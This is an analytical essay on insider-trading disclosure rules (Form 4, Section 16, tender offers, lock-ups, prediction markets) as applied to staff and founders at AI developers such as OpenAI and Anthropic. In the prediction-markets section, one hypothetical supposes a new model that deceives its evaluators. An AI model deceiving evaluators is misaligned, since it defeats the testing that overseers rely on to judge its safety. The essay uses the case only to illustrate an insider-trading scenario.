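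King & Spalding's *SEC exemptive order permits 10 business day offer periods* notes that private companies may use 10-business-day tender offers to let employees and investors sell shares. Gunderson Dettmer's *Tender Offer Exemptive Relief* says that offers by outside buyers do not qualify for the shorter period. Staff selling to an investor such as SoftBank must still get four weeks to decide, while staff selling to OpenAI may get only two.

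Under the same order, the public is entitled to know little about a private offer. A listed company that wants the shorter period must issue a press release on the day the offer opens, stating the buyer, the price, the class of shares and the closing date, while a private company only has to notify its shareholders. The order takes no position on whether sellers in either kind of offer receive enough information.

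Staff do have a right to some financial information under Rule 701, the exemption that lets private companies pay people in shares without registering the offering. According to the SEC's *Employee Benefit Plans* (2024), a company that issues more than $10 million of securities this way in 12 months must give the recipients certain financial and other information. Ropes & Gray's *SEC staff updates guidance on Rule 701 offering exemption* warns that a company that fails to inform every recipient in that period can lose the exemption for the whole offering.

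But Rule 701 disclosure is meant for employees deciding whether to accept shares as pay, not whether to sell them. For restricted stock units, the company must provide the information before it grants them, according to Epstein Becker Green's *SEC issues new guidance under Rule 701 for employee equity compensation*. An employee who received units in 2023 and sold the resulting shares in 2026 might have had only three-year-old accounts under this rule. The information also goes only to staff, not to the public.

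### Stiefel Laboratories

Form 4 rests on the idea that an insider may know more than the other party to the trade. When a private company buys shares from its own staff, the company may know more than the sellers.

Stiefel Laboratories was a family-owned Florida maker of skin treatments, and many of its employees held shares through a company stock plan. In December 2011 the SEC (2011) charged the company and its former chief executive, Charles Stiefel, with buying back those shares at prices they knew were far too low. The table sets out the allegations.

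| Buybacks | Price per share | What Charles Stiefel allegedly knew |
|---|---|---|
| November 2006 to April 2007 | $13,012 | Five private equity firms had made offers at valuations roughly 50% to 200% higher |
| July 2007 to June 2008 | $14,517 in the staff plan, less outside it | A private equity firm had invested at a valuation more than 300% higher |
| December 2008 to April 2009 | $16,469 | The company was looking for a buyer |

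GlaxoSmithKline, the British drug company, expressed interest in buying Stiefel Laboratories in January 2009. In March, according to the complaint, Charles Stiefel ordered that employees not be told about the talks and led shareholders to think that the company would stay in the family. On 20 April the company announced that GlaxoSmithKline would buy it for more than $68,000 a share. Someone who sold ten shares back to the company on 1 April received $164,690 for a stake that was worth over $680,000 less than three weeks later.

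When a company buys back shares for less than they are worth, the owners who keep their shares gain. The SEC alleged that shareholders who sold to Stiefel Laboratories lost more than $110 million. The SEC's *Stiefel Laboratories Inc. and Charles W. Stiefel* (2020) records final judgments totaling $37 million for shareholders, about a third of the alleged losses. The case ended in June 2020, more than 11 years after the last buyback, and neither defendant admitted or denied the allegations.

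The employees needed to hear about the other offers before they sold, and Form 4s from the staff would not have disclosed those offers. Each form would have shown an employee selling shares to the company at $16,469, and a reader looking for well-informed sellers would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The company would not have filed a Form 4 for its purchases. Charles Stiefel would not have had to report keeping his shares, since Form 4 records changes in a holding.

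The same question arises in any buyback at an AI developer, where managers may know about a coming funding round, an approach from a buyer or a much stronger model. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI misled the staff who sold in August 2026, but even without fraud, a seller could lose a lot by not knowing about other talks. In 2025, OpenAI's staff sold shares to SoftBank at a price 40% below what other investors paid soon afterwards.

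### Proposals to change the trigger

Senator Jack Reed introduced a bill in September 2022 that would have made size a reason to register. In the Congressional Record (2022), Reed complained that some of America's largest companies were exploiting weaknesses in the law to "stay or go dark". His bill, the U.S. Senate's *Private Markets Transparency and Accountability Act* (2022), would have required a company to register if its shares, excluding those held by affiliates, were worth more than $700 million, or if it had revenue above $5 billion and at least 5,000 employees, including contractors. The company would have had 18 months to register.

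A company worth $852 billion would meet the first test even if affiliates owned 99.9% of it, since the remaining 0.1% would be worth $852 million. The bill would also have let the SEC use private share sales to work out a company's value, so the price in a tender offer could have helped bring the company under the rules. Because the bill amended Section 12, directors, officers and large shareholders would automatically have had to file Form 4.

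William Samuel of the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions, urged senators to support the bill and listed employees among those who would benefit from the disclosure. A Senate committee held a hearing in December 2022, but the bill then died without a vote, according to LegiScan's *Private Markets Transparency and Accountability Act* (2022).

The SEC has also considered acting on its own. According to Alexander Platt, a law professor, it announced plans in 2021 to push the largest private companies into going public. The plans had stalled by the end of 2022, after critics questioned their legality and their main supporters left the agency. In January 2023 one commissioner suggested instead requiring regular reports from large private companies that raise money under Regulation D, a widely used exemption from registration. Those reports would have given the public more information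 about the companies, but insiders would still not have had to file Form 4, because the companies would still have had no registered class of shares.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, wants the SEC to make companies count the true owners of their shares, so that a pooled vehicle would no longer count as one holder. It also wants Congress to make large, widely held companies public. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Unicorns* describes a proposal by the law professor Jennifer Fan to give private companies worth more than $1 billion the same disclosure duties as public ones. Fan is concerned partly for employees, who lack the bargaining power that large investors use to get information. As of August 2026, the counting rule still treated an organisation as one holder and left out staff.

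A newsletter essay by dornamoini, *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, applies the idea to AI developers. It proposes that measures such as valuation, revenue and number of employees should trigger registration, without forcing any company to list. It argues that the developers' finances and governance concern the public because so many businesses now depend on their models. The essay says explicitly that this would not be a safety regime. It also says that no new statute is necessary, which is doubtful because, although the SEC can redefine a holder of record by rule, Congress wrote the asset and holder thresholds into the statute, and Reed evidently thought that a valuation test needed a bill.

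Even if Congress adopted one of the registration proposals, most of the 600 or so people who sold OpenAI stock in October 2025 would still not have to report their sales, because Section 16 covers so few people.

Recent policy has mostly moved towards lighter duties for companies. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to raise the threshold for its most demanding category of company reporting from $700 million of publicly held shares to $2 billion. According to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*, newly listed companies would enter that category after five years instead of one. Carlton Fields' *The INVEST Act* reports that in December 2025 the House of Representatives voted 302 to 123 for a bill meant to widen access to capital markets, and sent it to the Senate. But that same month the President signed the law that requires insiders at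 foreign companies to file Form 4s. Policymakers' reluctance to put more duties on companies does not seem to extend to reports by individual insiders.

### Are large private companies more dangerous?

These proposals stem from a dispute among legal scholars about "unicorns", private startups worth more than $1 billion. The investor Aileen Lee coined the term in 2013, when there were 39. By 2021 there were more than 600, according to *Taming Unicorns*, a summary by the law professor Matthew Wansley on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

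*Taming Unicorns* (Wansley, 2022) argues that misconduct at large private startups can stay hidden because their shares are hard to trade. At a listed company, a short seller who finds evidence of fraud can bet against the shares, publish the evidence and profit when the price falls. Analysts and financial journalists also have reasons to look for misconduct there. Nobody could easily bet against Theranos, the private blood-testing startup that had to void or correct nearly a million tests.

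Wansley proposes making private shares easier to trade. The proposal would abolish the 2,000-holder trigger for accredited investors, so a company could have any number of them without being forced to go public. Companies could no longer let some holders resell and not others. Companies with tradable shares would have to publish a limited amount of information.

This would remove the 2,000-holder trigger and so bring fewer private companies under Section 16, which means someone would have to add insiders' trades to the list of required disclosures. But it would also let staff choose when to sell and how much, so outsiders would learn more from their sales than from sales in a company-run offer with a cap and a fixed date.

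Platt's *Unicorniphobia*, which Platt summarized for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2021), disputes a wave of papers claiming that unicorns are especially prone to risky and illegal behavior because they escape the pressures on public companies. It also opposes the proposed remedies, which include compulsory listings, much wider disclosure and more trading in the shares. Platt's main example of the possible harm is Moderna, which spent years as a large private company before it developed a Covid-19 vaccine. Platt thinks Moderna might not have been ready to develop the vaccine as quickly under the proposed rules.

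Enron and WorldCom weaken Wansley's case, since both were listed companies that many analysts followed. Moderna is weak evidence for Platt's, because nobody can know how it would have developed under different rules. The concern about burdening a young company applies less to OpenAI, which has already prepared draft listing papers. For AI, Wansley's mechanism shares a weakness with insider filings, since a short seller gains by exposing a dangerous model only if the news would lower the share price.

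### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed draft papers with the SEC for a stock market listing, a week after Anthropic disclosed a similar step. OpenAI said it announced the filing because it expected the news to leak. It warned that a listing "may be a while", because some of the things it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

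The draft did not make Section 16 apply, because a registration must first take effect, and a company can leave a draft with the SEC for months or withdraw it.

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ruled out a listing in 2026. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that he thought it would be "ill-advised" to go public then, given "everything happening with safety". An Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI had just resigned and publicly accused AI developers of moving irresponsibly fast. Garfinkle takes the safety worries seriously but wonders whether they are also easier to talk about than more immediate concerns. By early December OpenAI had still not listed, and Altman had given no date beyond "not 2026".

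## What do insider filings show once an AI developer is listed?

Anthropic's first two weeks on Nasdaq, which it joined while OpenAI put off its own listing, are an early test of what the public can learn about a frontier developer from Section 16 filings. A few insiders reported the exact prices and amounts of their trades. The public learned almost nothing about trades by the rest of the staff, who were free to sell many times more shares than the founders sold.

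### The founders' sale

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells new shares to banks (underwriters), which resell them to investors at a price set before trading starts. Existing owners can also sell shares in the offering if the company lets them. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported beforehand that Anthropic was working on a plan to allow this.

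Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that all seven co-founders sold 3,378,378 shares each at $83, for about $280 million apiece. The founders seem to have chosen a round sum of money and converted it into shares, because Anthropic had first marketed the shares at $70 to $78, and $250 million divided by the $74 midpoint is 3,378,378.

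Investors could read about the sale before it happened. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated two days before trading began, lists 23,648,646 shares for the selling stockholders, exactly seven times 3,378,378. Investors then ordered about six times the shares on offer. The banks set the price at $83, and Anthropic increased its own sale from about 801 million new shares to about 956 million. The founders did not increase theirs, though the higher price brought each of them about $30 million more than the midpoint of the price range would have.

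Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, both sit on the board and had to report the sale on Form 4. Their forms added little because the prospectus (the document that describes an offering to investors) had already named all the sellers.

Novaknown mentions no Form 4s from the other five co-founders, and some or all of them may not have to file. According to Novaknown, eight officers and directors report their trades. Four of them are the two Amodeis, finance chief Krishna Rao and director Chris Liddell. That leaves four places for the five co-founders, so at least one must not be among the eight, and probably more, since boards usually have several outside members.

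The five could still have to file as large shareholders if all seven founders had agreed to act together in holding or voting their listed shares. The rules treat such a group as a single holder, and seven stakes of about 237 million shares would come to roughly 21% of the listed class. The founders' joint company holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, but that share belongs to a separate, unlisted class, so holding it doesn't by itself make anyone a 10% holder of the listed class.

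The prospectus named the five because they sold shares in the offering. If they are not Section 16 insiders, they could sell on the market next year without filing a Form 4, although any who are affiliates of the company might have to file a Form 144 notice.

### "Cashing out while the stock tanks"

The founders' sale became news again a few days later, when the share price fell below $83. The sequence of prices shows that the timing of a report can mislead readers.

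| Date in 2026 | Event | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November | Anthropic markets the shares to investors | $70–78 |
| 19 November, 6:05 a.m. | Anthropic files the final prospectus | $83 |
| 19 November, 11:50 a.m. | First public trade | $111.50 |
| 20 November | Banks buy the founders' shares | $83 |
| 20 November | Market close | $88.30 |
| 24 November | Market close | $81.91 |
| 2 December | Market close | $111.78 |

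In *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, published on 25 November, Tangermann (2026) suggested that the founders had seen "the writing on the wall" before the IPO. He acknowledged that nobody could determine their motives but thought the sales looked bad while ordinary investors were losing money.

The headline puts the events in the wrong order. The founders had decided how many shares to sell, and the banks had set the price, before the public could buy any, so the later fall can't have prompted the sale. But the banks took the shares on 20 November and the Amodeis' reports followed, just as the price was falling towards $83. A reader who saw only the filing date and the falling price could easily connect the two. According to a note on the forms, $83 was the price the underwriters paid in the offering.

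The founders knew more about Anthropic than any investor did, and they could still have been pessimistic when they decided to sell. But they kept almost all their stock. Dario Amodei, for example, sold about 1.4% of his. Keeping the rest is only mild evidence of confidence, because a much larger founder sale would probably have alarmed investors and lowered the price for everyone, and the founders had agreed not to sell their remaining shares for months.

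The recovery makes the pessimistic reading harder to defend. According to InsiderPrint's *Anthropic, PBC (ANT) Stock Insider Trading*, the shares closed at $111.78 on 2 December, when each founder's block would have been worth about $97 million more than it sold for in the offering. A sale that looked well timed at the close on 24 November therefore looked badly timed eight days later. InsiderPrint gives $81.91 as the low of its price range, which conflicts with Tangermann's report that the shares fell another 8% on 25 November.

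Novaknown makes a different complaint that fits the dates better. Public enthusiasm had raised the price the founders received, and most members of the public could not buy at that price. Those who bought at the first trade had lost 27% by 24 November. This is a criticism of how IPOs allocate shares, though, and doesn't depend on the founders knowing anything investors didn't.

One insider, Liddell, bought 60,240 shares in the offering at $83 each, for a total of almost exactly $5 million. Insider purchases have generally predicted returns better than sales have, so a reader who follows that research might give this purchase more weight than the founders' sales. But a director may also buy shares to show commitment to the company, and buying at the IPO price was attractive to anyone who could.

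Automated summaries add errors of their own. InsiderPrint's headline figure for Rao's sale on 27 November is $50.8 million, which matches only the larger of the two sale lines Rao reported. The total was about $75 million.

### 315 million shares that staff could sell

Anthropic's staff, as well as its founders, could sell shares in the first week. Existing holders usually have to wait until a lock-up ends, often about six months after an IPO. But Dina (2026) reported in *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day.

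MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts this allowance at up to 315 million shares. The allowance covered current and former employees and consultants, as well as non-founder directors and officers.

| | Founders | Staff and other non-founders |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 23.6 million sold | Up to 315 million available |
| Value at $83 | $1.96 billion | Up to $26.1 billion |
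| Who could learn the sellers' names? | Anyone, from the prospectus | Nobody outside, except for directors and officers who file Form 4 |
| Who could learn the total sold? | Anyone | Nobody outside |

The allowance was therefore more than 13 times the size of the founders' sale. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, but MarketWatch points out that the number sold by insiders can't be worked out from this volume. Staff sales under the allowance could have made up anywhere from none of the trading to 37% of it. Many other holders had a reason to sell, including the banks' clients who had received shares at $83 and could resell them at $111.50.

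In one respect, the public knows less about these sales than about OpenAI's tender offers. Journalists could report the total for OpenAI's October 2025 offer because it was a single deal and people close to it were willing to talk. Anthropic staff could have sold almost four times as much in one morning, through ordinary brokers, to buyers who did not know who was selling. The total may never be known unless Anthropic or the brokers publish it.

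Few people have to report. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts Anthropic's workforce at roughly 5,300 and the reported value of their combined equity at $232 billion, an average of almost $44 million each. If Novaknown's count of eight filers is right, there is about one filer for every 660 employees. The share of employees who file is even smaller, because some of the eight are outside directors. Only three current employees, the Amodeis and Rao, are identifiable as filers.

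Novaknown found that none of the eight had reported a market sale by 26 November. Rao sold the next day, presumably using the same 10% allowance. Those 830,000 shares are about 0.25% of the 315 million.

### A lock-up in stages

A lock-up that ends all at once can flood the market with shares on a single day. Anthropic's holders agreed to a staggered release instead. MarketWatch lists the first stages:

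| Date | Shares released |
|---|---|
| First trading day | 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

More shares become available to sell after each set of results, roughly every two weeks, until holders can sell them all. The lock-up agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those that could come from options, RSUs and convertible notes.

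Each group has its own schedule. Larger holders can start selling in mid-December, according to Novaknown, while staff can sell another 35% of their shares after the 2026 results. If 315 million is 10% of what staff and the other non-founders hold, they will then be able to sell about 1.1 billion shares, worth roughly $91 billion at the IPO price. The founders can each sell 29% of their holdings, or about 69 million shares, from mid-May 2027, about 180 days after the listing. A founder who sold all of those shares at $83 would receive about $5.7 billion.

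These dates will shape any record of staff sales. Thousands of people become able to sell on the same day, shortly after the company publishes its annual results, so heavy selling that week would be weak evidence of hidden bad news. Tender offers also bunch sales together, but here staff can choose any day the company lets them trade once the restrictions lift. The price also moves, so they have to decide whether to sell at today's price or wait.

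OpenAI and Anthropic also limited each person's sales differently. OpenAI's $30 million cap let small holders sell a larger percentage of their stock than big holders could, while Anthropic's first release let everyone sell the same 10%. Under either kind of limit, sales figures don't show how much more the people who reached it wanted to sell.

Staff sales should become more informative as the lock-up runs out, since employees will then choose how much to sell and when. Comparing a researcher's sales before and after an internal discovery would then be more meaningful, but under current rules there will be no public record of those sales.

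### A trading plan for every employee?

On 23 July, four months before the listing, The Information reported that Anthropic's managers were discussing with outside advisers whether to make ordinary employees sell through pre-arranged 10b5-1 plans (summarised in 茄子, 2026, *Anthropic被曝9月上市，还要限制员工出售股票*). Such a rule would have taken away much of the employees' choice about when to sell.

Listed companies normally let most employees trade during a window of a few weeks after each set of results. The law firm Gibson Dunn found that only 13% of companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large US companies, required or encouraged even directors and top executives to trade solely through prearranged plans. Anthropic would have applied such a rule to thousands of people.

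The reason was partly that Anthropic wanted information to keep moving freely among its staff after the IPO, according to a person familiar with the discussions. 董 explains in *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例* that Dario Amodei gives staff long talks twice a month on a wide range of subjects and often speaks bluntly on the company's internal chat. The more employees know, the more of them could face accusations of trading on inside information. A compulsory plan would let the company keep sharing information with them without closing the trading window each time. It would also spread their sales over a longer period, reducing pressure on the share price.

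Liz Walsh, a capital markets lawyer at Mayer Brown, said that employees in such a plan could no longer trade as they wished. But she also saw more companies considering the idea, especially startups with a lot of secret technology, because insider-trading allegations are expensive and distracting.

Anthropic had reportedly not decided by July whether to require staff to sell through trading plans, and there is no public sign that it has since imposed the rule. MarketWatch and Novaknown describe the final prospectus's terms for staff sales without mentioning compulsory plans. The first-day allowance doesn't rule out such a requirement, because ordinary employees could have adopted plans in October and need to wait only 30 days before trading under them. Rao apparently sold without a plan, which is some evidence against a universal rule, but a rule for staff might not have covered executives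 or might not yet have taken effect.

Anthropic's first annual report should show in 2027 whether staff need a trading plan to sell their shares. SEC rules require listed companies to attach their insider-trading policy to their annual report, and the policy has to cover employees as well as directors and officers.

A compulsory trading plan would prevent some of the trades that a reporting rule is supposed to expose. An engineer who discovered a serious fault in June could not speed up sales scheduled under a plan adopted in March, so a sale in June would reveal nothing about what the engineer knew. Decisions to adopt, change or cancel a plan would be more revealing, but companies must disclose them only for directors and officers.

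### Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google, both outside investors in Anthropic, appear to be Section 16 insiders because each held more than 10% of the company when it listed. Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. At $83 a share, the stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion.

But all of it is Class N stock, which has no votes except where the law requires them, and the 10% test counts voting shares. Neither company therefore appears to be a 10% holder under Form 4 rules. The test also counts voting shares that a holder has the right to acquire within 60 days, but this is unlikely to change the result. Class N shares generally convert into voting Class A shares only when an unaffiliated outsider acquires them, so Amazon can't convert its own shares in order to vote them.

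Amazon also holds notes it could convert into more shares. Full conversion would raise its stake to 23.6%. For now, the terms allow conversion only while Amazon's stake is no more than 12%, a limit it chose not to waive for the IPO. If the notes convert into non-voting stock, Amazon could pass 20% and still not have to file.

Either company could therefore sell a stake worth over $100 billion without filing a Form 4, once the lock-up allowed it. Investors would eventually see a sale that large in the seller's own accounts, but those come out only quarterly. Amazon, for example, reported gains of $62.9 billion on private investments in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from Anthropic.

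Both companies also know more about Anthropic than ordinary investors do. Their cloud marketplaces, together with Microsoft's, produced about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warned investors that the arrangements let cloud providers see its pricing and commercial terms across their platforms. A cloud provider might notice a drop in customers' use of Anthropic's models well before the next quarterly report. The insider-trading ban may apply to a sale based on that knowledge, but Section 16 would not require the provider to report the sale.

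### The heads of AI at other listed companies

Most of Anthropic's publicly traded rivals are parts of much larger companies. The head of the AI laboratory at such a company may not count as an officer under Section 16, because that depends on whether they make policy for the whole company or run one of its principal units.

Companies generally use their list of executive officers to decide who files Form 4, so what the filings show can depend on a company's own judgement. In 2025, Alphabet's list did not include Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Microsoft's did not include Mustafa Suleyman, who joined in 2024 to run its AI division. The chief executives, Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella, do have to file, as do the finance chiefs. As AI becomes a bigger part of both businesses, it will be harder to argue that the person in charge of it does not run a principal unit.

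It is less clear whether Alexandr Wang, whom Meta appointed chief AI officer in 2025, has to file Form 4s, because his title alone doesn't determine this. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, has filed them, so a technical role doesn't exempt someone who helps set company policy.

SpaceX, which owns xAI as well as its rocket business, has been subject to Section 16 since it listed in June 2026. As its chief executive, Elon Musk must report his trades in its shares. An executive who works only for xAI would also have to file if they made policy for SpaceX as a whole. Researchers at xAI would not have to file, even if SpaceX shares made up most of their wealth.

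Requiring more staff at these companies to file might not reveal much about AI. A sale of Alphabet shares by Hassabis could reflect his view of search advertising, cloud computing or an antitrust case. An alarming result at Google DeepMind would have to matter a great deal to move Alphabet's share price, while the same result at Anthropic would concern its only business.

Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in January 2026 in Hong Kong, where insiders report under Part XV of the Securities and Futures Ordinance. Directors and chief executives must report any dealing in their company's shares, normally within three business days, one more than the American rule allows. Shareholders must report once they hold 5% of the voting shares, half the American threshold, and again when their stake crosses a whole percentage point.

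Hong Kong's disclosure rules cover fewer staff than Form 4 does. A finance chief or head of research who doesn't sit on the board has no duty to report as an officer. Hong Kong relies more on restricting when directors can trade. Its listing rules generally bar them from dealing in the company's shares in the 60 days before annual results and the 30 days before half-year results. The new US law on foreign insiders doesn't add reporting for companies without a class of shares registered with the SEC.

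### Shares in other companies

Form 4 covers only trades in the insider's own company, but someone at an AI developer may know just as much that would move another company's share price.

In August 2016, Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the US cancer-drug maker Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy the company. Within minutes, he bought options on the shares of Incyte, a similar company, expecting the deal to make investors value such companies more highly. Incyte's shares rose by about 8% when the news came out, and he made about $107,000. The SEC sued, and in 2024 a jury found him liable for insider trading. The judge ordered him to pay a penalty of about $321,000, three times his profit, and he appealed.

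The case is often called "shadow trading". The SEC argued that Panuwat had misused his employer's information, relying partly on a company policy that forbade staff to use such information to trade in other listed companies. He would not have had to report the trade on Form 4 even if he had been Medivation's chief executive, because he bought no Medivation securities.

Employees of AI developers have similar opportunities. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. The chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC invested in Anthropic alongside its IPO. An employee who knew that Anthropic was about to place or cancel a huge order with one of these companies might profit more by trading that company's shares than Anthropic's. Dina reported that Broadcom was up 2.9% and Alphabet 4.1% before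 the market opened on the day of the IPO, although shares in general were also rising.

It isn't clear how often people trade on this kind of knowledge. The Norwegian executives who did well trading their own employer's shares had no such success with shares in other companies, which is somewhat reassuring. But few of them worked for a company whose orders could move the share prices of several of the world's largest businesses.

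### Prediction markets

A prediction market lets people trade contracts on future events. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 20 cents implies a chance of about 20%. Traders can bet on when a developer will release its next model or which company will have the best one by a certain date, and some of the developers' staff know the answers in advance.

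Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. The employee's trades would not have appeared on a Form 4 even if OpenAI had been listed, because a contract on a product launch is not a share in the company or a right to one. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, oversees such contracts, and its anti-fraud rule can apply to people who trade on information they have misappropriated.

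People may use these markets to trade on the kind of knowledge that share sales are least likely to reveal. Suppose a tester finds that a new model deceives its evaluators and expects the company to delay the release by two months. The share price might hardly move, but the tester could still profit by betting on the delay. If a contract that pays $1 in the event of a delay costs 20 cents, the tester can buy 10,000 contracts for $2,000 and collect $10,000 if the release is delayed.

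Outsiders can sometimes see more of the trading on prediction markets than of staff share sales. Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, records trades on a public blockchain, where anyone can look up each bet's size, time, price and account. A large bet from a new account shortly before an announcement can attract attention the same day. Unlike a Form 4, however, the blockchain record does not name the account's owner.

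## What would disclosure of staff sales achieve, and what would it cost?

Requiring a Form 4 from every employee would show outsiders who sold shares, when they now see only a single total or nothing at all. Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for such a rule at AI developers, or a detailed case against one. Supporters might want to protect the people who buy the shares, to expose conflicts of interest among those who make or influence safety decisions, or to warn the public of dangers that a developer is hiding. These aims require different information, and a sale that worries someone with one aim can reassure someone with another.

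### Protecting the people who buy the shares

The buyers of staff shares at private developers are mostly large professional investors. According to press reports, those in OpenAI's October 2025 offer included SoftBank, the venture firm Thrive Capital, the Abu Dhabi investor MGX and the fund manager T. Rowe Price. Before agreeing on a price, such investors can ask for accounts, forecasts and safety test results, and can decline to buy if the company refuses. They also learn how much stock the staff are selling before most other people do, because they are paying for it. They could ask for a breakdown by department, without names, and offer less if the safety team was selling far more than everyone else. It isn't clear whether any has done so. In a buyback, the company is the buyer and already has a list of every seller.

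Smaller investors have less power, and those who own part of a special-purpose vehicle that holds a developer's shares usually can't question the developer at all. They also lack the company's accounts, and a list of staff sales would be a poor substitute. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, want the SEC to count the investors behind such vehicles and to narrow the exemption that leaves employee shareholders out of the count. They also want listed companies to promptly report serious AI incidents, including major outages and important changes to a model's safeguards. Their article comes closer to the subject than most, but doesn't propose that staff report their trades.

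Once a developer lists, the general public can buy its shares. Republican state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine OpenAI before it goes public, and The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reports a fear that self-dealing could hurt state pension funds and small investors who would own the shares through index funds. Those investors wouldn't use insider filings, because an index fund buys a company's shares whatever the company's insiders do. They would benefit only if other people's use of the filings made the share price more accurate.

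The amount at stake could still be larger than at an ordinary company, because AI staff have so much to sell. If Anthropic's staff had sold every share they were allowed to sell on the first day, at the IPO price, and the shares had then lagged the market by 1%, the buyers would have lost about $260 million relative to the market. But insiders' sales have on average been weak predictors of later returns, so the actual loss might be close to zero.

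### When a sale reduces a conflict of interest

Someone worried about conflicts of interest looks at the same sales differently. Imagine that a developer must choose between releasing a model now and delaying it for three months of safety work, and that a delay would cut the share price by 10%. Three invented people have a say in the decision:

| Person | Held last month | Sold since then | Holds now | Would lose from a delay | Would file a Form 4 for the month? |
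|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | $50 million | $30 million | $20 million | $2 million | Yes |
| Omar | $50 million | Nothing | $50 million | $5 million | No |
| Priya | $2 million | Nothing | $2 million | $0.2 million | No |

An investor might take Nora's sale as a sign of trouble. But the sale also makes Nora a better judge of the release, because a delay would now put $3 million less of Nora's money at risk. Omar files nothing, despite having the strongest financial reason to release the model early.

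Nora's Form 4 would show the remaining $20 million, but people who never sell file nothing, and they may have the biggest conflicts. A regular statement of holdings would therefore be more useful for identifying conflicts than a record of trades, which would mainly keep the statement up to date. Even a statement of holdings wouldn't show how much of a person's wealth is in the company. Priya's $2 million may be nearly everything Priya owns, while Omar might have another fortune elsewhere.

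The attorneys general have made the investor's argument about Sam Altman, who has no direct equity in OpenAI. According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*, they complained in a letter that his finances therefore have "only limited alignment with OpenAI's financial performance". Someone worried about unsafe releases would see his lack of a stake as an advantage, because he would lose less money by delaying a model.

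Chris Liddell's purchase of $5 million of Anthropic shares in the IPO may have encouraged investors, but it also gave him, a member of the board that oversees the company's safety decisions, $5 million more to lose if the share price falls.

### The stakes that came out in court

The public learned about the largest holdings at OpenAI through a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, sued over its conversion into a for-profit business. At the trial in spring 2026, Greg Brockman testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion and that he had put none of his own money into the company, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026).

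Musk's lawyers used the stake to question Brockman's motives. One asked why he had not given most of the money to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and questioned him about a 2017 journal entry that read "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The American Bazaar reported that Brockman also disclosed stakes in two startups that Altman had backed and a share in Altman's family fund. Musk's side argued that these ties gave Brockman a reason to support Altman. Even if OpenAI had been a listed company, Brockman's insider filings would not have included these outside interests.

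Two statements of a person's holdings can reveal much of what a list of trades would. According to Reuters, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified that his stake was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion in May 2026. He left in 2024 and now runs a competitor, Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI's valuation rose 46%, from $500 billion in October 2025 to $730 billion in March 2026, not counting new investment. The value of his stake rose about 40%, which is close to that allowing for rounding, so he probably sold little or nothing in between.

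Altman's conflicts of interest come mostly from his investments outside OpenAI. An exhibit at the trial listed his stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, together worth more than $2 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest was $1.7 billion in Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant and agreed in 2024 to supply OpenAI with energy. Altman testified that he took no part in that decision for either company, though he had earlier asked OpenAI's board to look into working with Helion and had vouched for the deal. If OpenAI went public now, his Form 3 might show no OpenAI shares, and it would not include any of these other investments.

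The exhibit also showed that Altman had sold his stake in Reddit by the end of 2025. The stake was worth over $600 million when Reddit listed in 2024, and OpenAI signed a content deal with Reddit that May. Here the date of the sale does matter to the conflict, because it would show whether Altman still owned the shares while the two companies were negotiating, which can't be determined from a statement of his holdings at the end of 2025.

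The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman on 8 May about his investments. It cited press reports that he had proposed OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, at a price that would have raised Helion's valuation more than sixfold. Some staff had reportedly avoided an internal chat channel about the proposal for fear that their comments would end up in court. The committee asked for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies and a briefing on how its audit committee applies them, but not for a record of anyone's share sales.

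### Safety staff, trustees and outside testers

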